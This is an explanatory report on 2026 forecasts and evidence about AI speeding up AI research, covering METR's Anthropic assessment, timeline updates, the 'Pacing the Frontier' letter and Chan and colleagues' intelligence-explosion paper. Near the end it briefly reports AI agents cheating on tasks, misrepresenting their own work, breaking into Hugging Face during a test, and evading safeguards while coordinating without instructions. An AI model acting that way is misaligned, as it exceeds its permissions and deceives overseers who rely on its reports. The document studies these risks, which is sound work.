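METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons it had estimated for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons had still grown roughly tenfold in a year. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

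The measure therefore stopped working before it could settle the dispute over the April 2025 model. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was a month and a half, or about 250 working hours, at an 80% success rate. Even at a 50% success rate, going from 16 hours to 250 takes another four doublings. The data up to 16 hours fit both a fast exponential and the accelerating curve that titotal criticised.

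In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He made this second change because of how capable Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to him, and it did not follow from METR's data.

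| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August, the forecasters wanted an approach that relied less on time horizons, since they could not agree on what horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite one would be enough. One alternative was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the speedup above 1x doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. Growing from 1 to 19 would take that speedup 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

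The answer depends on a starting value that people find hard to judge. Lifland and colleagues mention METR's 1.04 as a rough lower bound. With that value the extra speed is only 0.04, and reaching 19 would take almost nine doublings, until spring 2030. The five-month doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their average estimate of their speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which, taken literally, means the extra speed doubled every two months. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but if that bias is constant, it would affect the trend less than the level.

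The August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could, and their ranges remained wide. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasters moved their dates for automated coding earlier, but they also changed their model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

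### Code written and tasks completed

Some of the most quoted figures on research automation came from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its main codebase. Tom's Hardware reported that the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. It noted that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public.

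Figures like these encouraged the idea that the scenario's feedback loop had begun. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) called the loop "structurally visible" and quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as saying that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But a rise in AI's share of code from 80% to 100% might not make research much faster if people still have to decide what to build and check whether it works.

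Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. That assumption is doubtful, since AI can easily produce long code, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

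Employees' estimates were even harder to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic should value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post called this very unlikely but said that such a gain, if real, would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner.

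Tests on complete tasks are closer to research. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In another internal test, each model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Speeding up training code is useful to an AI developer, but the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result. Lambert had argued that research depends more on choosing goals that are harder to score.

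Anthropic has also shared a graph showing how the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation has changed over time, and the AI Futures Project later used it in a forecast. The graph covers more than coding but does not measure the pace of research. If AI did a quarter of the tasks, research would not necessarily be a quarter faster, because those tasks might be easier than the rest or might not be the ones limiting progress.

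In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards the second. These targets do not show whether OpenAI's research has become faster.

### Measuring the pace inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company reaches this threshold when it makes, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline rate. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under the policy, this is different from doubling researchers'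 productivity.

METR was unconvinced by Anthropic's first attempts to show that it was safely below such a level. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

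METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to the end of October. Its staff examined training data, computing power and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and had the right to remove confidential information from the published report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to measuring how much AI speeds up AI development, which is central to the takeoff argument. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

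The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

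The measured pace also depended on whether unreleased models were counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and newer internal models raised METR's figure to 1.9.

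METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found persuasive on this point. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

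METR also described weaknesses in its estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

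Even a real twelvefold gain for individuals would be consistent with a twofold acceleration if experiments and computing power limit research. METR's interviews suggest another limit, because people remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to the Indian Express. METR still saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about them several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

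A separate review of the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic then changed its position, telling investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

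Zinner points out that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected. The decision shows what a well-informed company believed about its own future, but outsiders cannot test that belief.

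### The authors return to 2027

On the day of the filing, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In the scenario, the speed of overall progress doesn't roughly double until March 2027, and they concluded that reality was five months ahead of the story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

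All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance of an AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

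| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in employees' reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

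In AI 2027 this milestone comes in August 2027, so after more than a year of forecasting later dates, the authors had almost returned to their original timeline. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors and had no firm explanation of why their earlier model had underestimated the pace of progress. Several of the methods also use Anthropic's figures about itself, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be.

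The speed-up they started from is also uncertain. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI makes progress about 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast. The low end would be behind the scenario's pace, while the high end would put Anthropic well ahead of it. The 80% is a guess, and METR studied only one company.

The change over time would support the scenario more strongly than any single value. One version of the authors' calculation assumed that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is the kind of acceleration that AI 2027 describes for the months before AI takes over research, but both figures are uncertain estimates. When the authors required their full model to match both, it predicted that a superhuman researcher would arrive later than when it had to match only the November figure. The multipliers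 of 25 and 250 remained untested, since people still directed Anthropic's research.

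## Researchers' public positions in 2026

In the 2025 interviews, a PhD student worried that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion would look like a crackpot. A year later, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had signed a public statement about automated AI research, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had co-written a paper on intelligence explosions. The subject had clearly become respectable, but it is less clear that many more researchers had come to expect a takeoff lasting months.

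### A conference workshop on recursive self-improvement

In April 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro called "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement". Field and colleagues place it at a different conference, ICML, but ICLR's programme and the workshop's website both list it at ICLR.

The organising committee included Mingchen Zhuge and Jürgen Schmidhuber of KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, and researchers from ByteDance, Tencent, Meta and Google DeepMind. Tencent and Meta sponsored the workshop. Schmidhuber's involvement connects it with the older idea of a single program rewriting itself. In 2003 he described the Gödel machine, which changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. The reading list the organisers published for ICLR includes both the Gödel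 machine and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms.

The organisers wrote that recursive self-improvement was moving from thought experiments to deployed systems. Their examples were modest: agents that rewrite their own prompts or code, and robots that adjust their controllers using incoming sensor data. They wrote that "we care about loops that actually get better", and wanted contributors to specify what changes in a system, when and how it changes, and what evidence there is of improvement.

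They accepted 110 papers. In ICLR's *Accepted Papers*, no spotlight paper, poster or short paper has a title that mentions takeoff or an intelligence explosion. Many concern methods that already had other names, such as self-play, synthetic training data and adaptation while a model is in use. In self-play, for instance, a model might write coding problems for itself, attempt them, and train on the solutions that pass a test. This can make the model better at coding, but it will not accelerate AI progress unless the better model also finds better ways to train its successors. A few papers, including one on estimating depth in video, seem to have little to do with self-improvement.

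Some of the papers were much closer to AI 2027's mechanism, automated AI research. One of the four papers chosen for a full talk, listed in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), was about whether language model agents can automate post-training, the stage of development that Lambert led for the Olmo models. Others were about automated AI research that checks ideas by running them, or about whether language models can discover scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with size. Jeff Clune, a machine learning researcher at the University of British Columbia, gave *Invited Talk 5* (2026). He had helped build an automated pipeline that proposed research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at another machine learning workshop. The Rio organisers did not accept papers written by AI.

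The workshop therefore shows that "recursive self-improvement" had become a normal label for technical work. Most people who used the term there meant feedback loops they could build and measure, and they could do this work without expecting a takeoff, fast or slow.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They added that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict, but that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated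 AI development.

The statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

The number of signers grew quickly. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. Mowshowitz also reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher, of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening:

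| Company | Signers | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares don't measure how many researchers at each company agreed with the statement. The signers included recruiters, salespeople and product managers, and some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind. Many employees may not have heard of the statement on its first day. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than the average employee. Those who signed included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

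Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI could also sign the statement without contradicting their companies, because both companies endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Even so, almost a quarter of the first-day signers chose to stay anonymous.

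What a signature says about takeoff speed is limited by the wording. Someone who thinks a takeoff lasting months has a 5% chance could reasonably call that a real risk, and so could someone who thinks it has a 90% chance. The comments that signers left beside their names confirm that they disagreed:

- Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.
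- Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of progress was dangerous yet, but thought automated research could make it so over the next couple of years.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated AI research was the right thing, or the only thing, for the government to be able to pace.
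- Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley and vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought it might never be necessary, but wanted the tools to exist before a crisis.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger of extinction, but he approved of its sentence about acceleration and took it as a sign of wide agreement among the signers. That seems right if the agreement is only that rapid acceleration is possible and serious enough to prepare for.

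### Chan and colleagues' case for an intelligence explosion

The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy released the paper by Chan and colleagues on 28 September. Its 22 authors included some of the best-known people in machine learning, among them Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clune, Song, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the computer vision researcher Philip Torr and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

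About half the authors were not machine learning researchers, including the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who heads its public benefit work. Davidson and Eth were also authors, and Greenblatt, Ho, Wu and Cunningham commented on drafts, so the people who developed the economic case for takeoff through research automation helped to write and review the paper. The paper was new in that prominent machine learning researchers put their own names to the argument, a much stronger commitment than commenting on a draft of AI 2027 or recommending that others read it.

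Chan and colleagues attribute the basic idea to Turing and Good. They argue that the evidence has changed, because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier. They add that AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. However, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

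They conclude from this evidence that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date is cautious compared with the METR trend they cite. If a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 doubled every three months, it would exceed 8,000 hours by mid-2028, or about four years of full-time work. But companies would want success rates above 50%, and real projects are less tidy than METR's tasks.

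The rest of the argument is the familiar loop, in which better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce that builds still better ones. The supplement estimates how large the workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In tests on RE-Bench, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, so

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000 researcher-days per day.

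The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. It assumes today's running costs and uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for its customers.

This workforce could grow even without new chips. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same spending would buy a hundred times as many automated researchers after eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But some of the fall in cost came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer.

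### The frictions they grant

Chan and colleagues discuss four broad frictions that could prevent this loop from becoming an explosion. They think it is possible to overcome two of them, diminishing returns and long training runs, though they have no direct evidence on how much training runs would slow progress.

Shortages of computing power and data could also slow progress. The evidence on computing power is mixed, for the reasons Whitfill and Wu found. The authors expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Recent systems rely more on synthetic data and problems with checkable answers. The authors think this approach suits AI research better than biology, where an agent might have to wait for an experiment on living cells.

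The evidence on tasks that resist automation is indirect. Chan and colleagues rely on a July 2026 model by Davidson, Korinek and two other economists in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the obstacle these tasks pose. But that model includes progress in hardware as well as software, while Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with an explosion driven by software alone. They admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

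They conclude that "a coherent pathway" to an explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. They think the explosion has not started but may be getting close. They accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued something similar.

AI 2027 plays only a small part in the paper. An endnote about the mid-2028 extrapolation ends with a "see also" reference to it, and the policy section cites its tabletop exercise as an example of a war game. The authors also cite *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work from the same forecasters, on international agreements and deterrence. They take none of their estimates of speed from the scenario, and those estimates are lower:

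| | AI 2027 | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When AI can do AI research | Better than any human researcher by August 2027 | Projects lasting months possibly by mid-2028, and full automation possibly within a few years |
| Speed afterwards | Algorithmic progress 25 times faster at once and 250 times faster within months | Ten times faster after about 17 months, if returns to research effort hold up and no other bottleneck appears |
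| Certainty | One detailed story, with wide ranges in the supplements | An explosion is possible, and the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed |
| Loss of control | Happens in the story unless developers slow down | One of three main risks, along with progress too fast for society and the erosion of checks on power |

Marcus had complained that AI 2027 described one vivid future without comparing it with others. That objection does not apply to Chan and colleagues, who don't tell a story or commit to a date. But their main claim is hard to refute because they never give a probability of an intelligence explosion. Someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 80% could both have signed the paper.

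They do ask companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. These measurements would narrow the disagreement. They also recommend that governments prepare ways to limit the pace of automated research, because an explosion, even if unlikely, would be too fast to prepare for once it had begun.

### Yann LeCun's objection to the premise

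Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, but he took no part in their paper, as HotNews.ro reported in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He had been Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs. Three days after the paper came out, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he also considered Amodei "deluded".

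LeCun gave his technical reason in a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, he said large language models are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. These models learn mainly to predict the next word. He prefers an architecture called JEPA, which learns an internal representation of its environment and uses it to anticipate what will happen. He thinks AI needs a model of the physical world, and that text alone will not provide one.

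If LeCun is right, further progress in language models will not lead to general human-level AI. But an AI system might be able to automate much of AI research without understanding the physical world as people do, since AI researchers work mostly with code, data and test results. Automated researchers might even help develop the kind of architecture LeCun wants. Chan and colleagues count entirely new approaches to AI among the software advances that could drive an explosion. LeCun's argument is strongest where research requires judgement that language models may never acquire, which was also Lambert's concern.

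LeCun also attacked the motives of people who warn about AI. He said they partly wanted to look ethical and suffered from "an enormous superiority complex", and he linked Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. These criticisms are irrelevant to how fast automated research would go. LeCun has his own stake in the dispute, since his company is pursuing an alternative to language models.

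### Karpathy, Narayanan and Kapoor

Andrej Karpathy, a machine learning researcher and OpenAI co-founder, is harder to place among the dissenters. On the No Priors podcast, he said the most interesting kind of self-improvement was probably what frontier labs were already working on. According to Turing Post, he meant experimenting on smaller models, making the process as autonomous as possible and taking researchers out of most of the execution. People could still contribute ideas without having to carry out each one.

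His description resembles the middle stage of AI 2027, in which AI does the experiments and people supply research taste, but it isn't a prediction of a fast takeoff. If people still supply the ideas, or if results from small models do not carry over to large ones, automating the experiments could make a lab considerably faster without causing an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would make their view of AI as normal technology more likely to be wrong. In February 2026 they and several colleagues published *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Chan and colleagues cite it in a passage on the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, which sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their own work. An unreliable agent can still be useful for research if a quick test exposes its mistakes. Where mistakes are hard to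 detect, people must keep checking the agent's work, and the speed of the whole process depends on how fast they can do it.

### Is AI helping to build AI anything new?

In November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several people at other labs disputed what this meant. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, describes the reactions in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Some prominent members of the AI safety community said the report made them feel physically ill. Sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, questioned the finding. According to Ball, the sceptics objected that the report lacked empirical rigour, largely because Anthropic had removed so much from the public version, and that spending on computing power might be driving the progress.

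Ball distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and develops its successor on its own. He thinks strong recursion has never happened, and he sees almost no evidence of it at the AI companies. METR had found faster progress on "well-specified" tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specified them.

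He also identifies a possible gap in METR's reasoning. METR was confident only that computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Automated engineers and experimenters also need computing power to run, and every frontier lab has expanded this enormously. If that expansion caused the acceleration, progress may keep accelerating only while companies can afford to continue it.

Chan and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with iron. They agree that older technologies had feedback loops, such as better chips that run better chip-design software, but argue that AI could do a much larger share of the work of making its successor. Weak and strong recursion would then differ in degree, and a lab could move gradually from one to the other. Ball accepts that even weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster than ever over the next year or so. The multipliers of 25 and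 above in AI 2027 require something close to strong recursion, because people who still had to specify every task would slow the process.

In September, Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. OpenAI and Anthropic both said at the time that such self-improvement was not happening yet. Ball opposes a general ban on using AI for AI research, but he wants laws that keep people in practical control of it, so he and Bengio disagree less than their tone suggests.

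Outside the field, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argued in a September guest post on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Chan and colleagues might agree, since they do not think one has started. In November, Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) doubted that this was the right debate for people worried about AI safety. Smith introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion through Vernor Vinge's novels, where AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it crosses some threshold. Neither AI 2027 nor Chan and colleagues describe anything so sudden, but the older picture evidently still shaped how many people understood the argument.

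### The reasons people gave for changing their minds

Few researchers explained publicly why their views had changed. Those who did mostly cited what AI systems could now do, often with examples from their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote beside his signature on the July letter that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but that he now gave Claude high-level instructions and it ran experiments faster than he ever could have. He expected this trend to continue, possibly until AI development was dramatically faster and needed almost no human input.

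Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had spent three years testing AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, said the pace had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she revised her predictions. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now he rather wished they were harder.

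Other people reacted to incidents. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Vie McCoy, another signer from OpenAI, wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than she and her colleagues had thought. In a post on 11 September, the same month as his call for a ban, Bengio discussed agents that had evaded safeguards and coordinated without instructions. Before the break-in, Mowshowitz, a commentator and not a researcher, thought it was too early to force labs to slow down. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its alignment problems.

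The break-in is good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but it is weak evidence of how fast those agents could improve AI. Cloud's experience is more relevant to takeoff because it concerns the speed of research. But he described how quickly one person could run experiments, and METR had found that such gains do not fully carry over to a company's progress.
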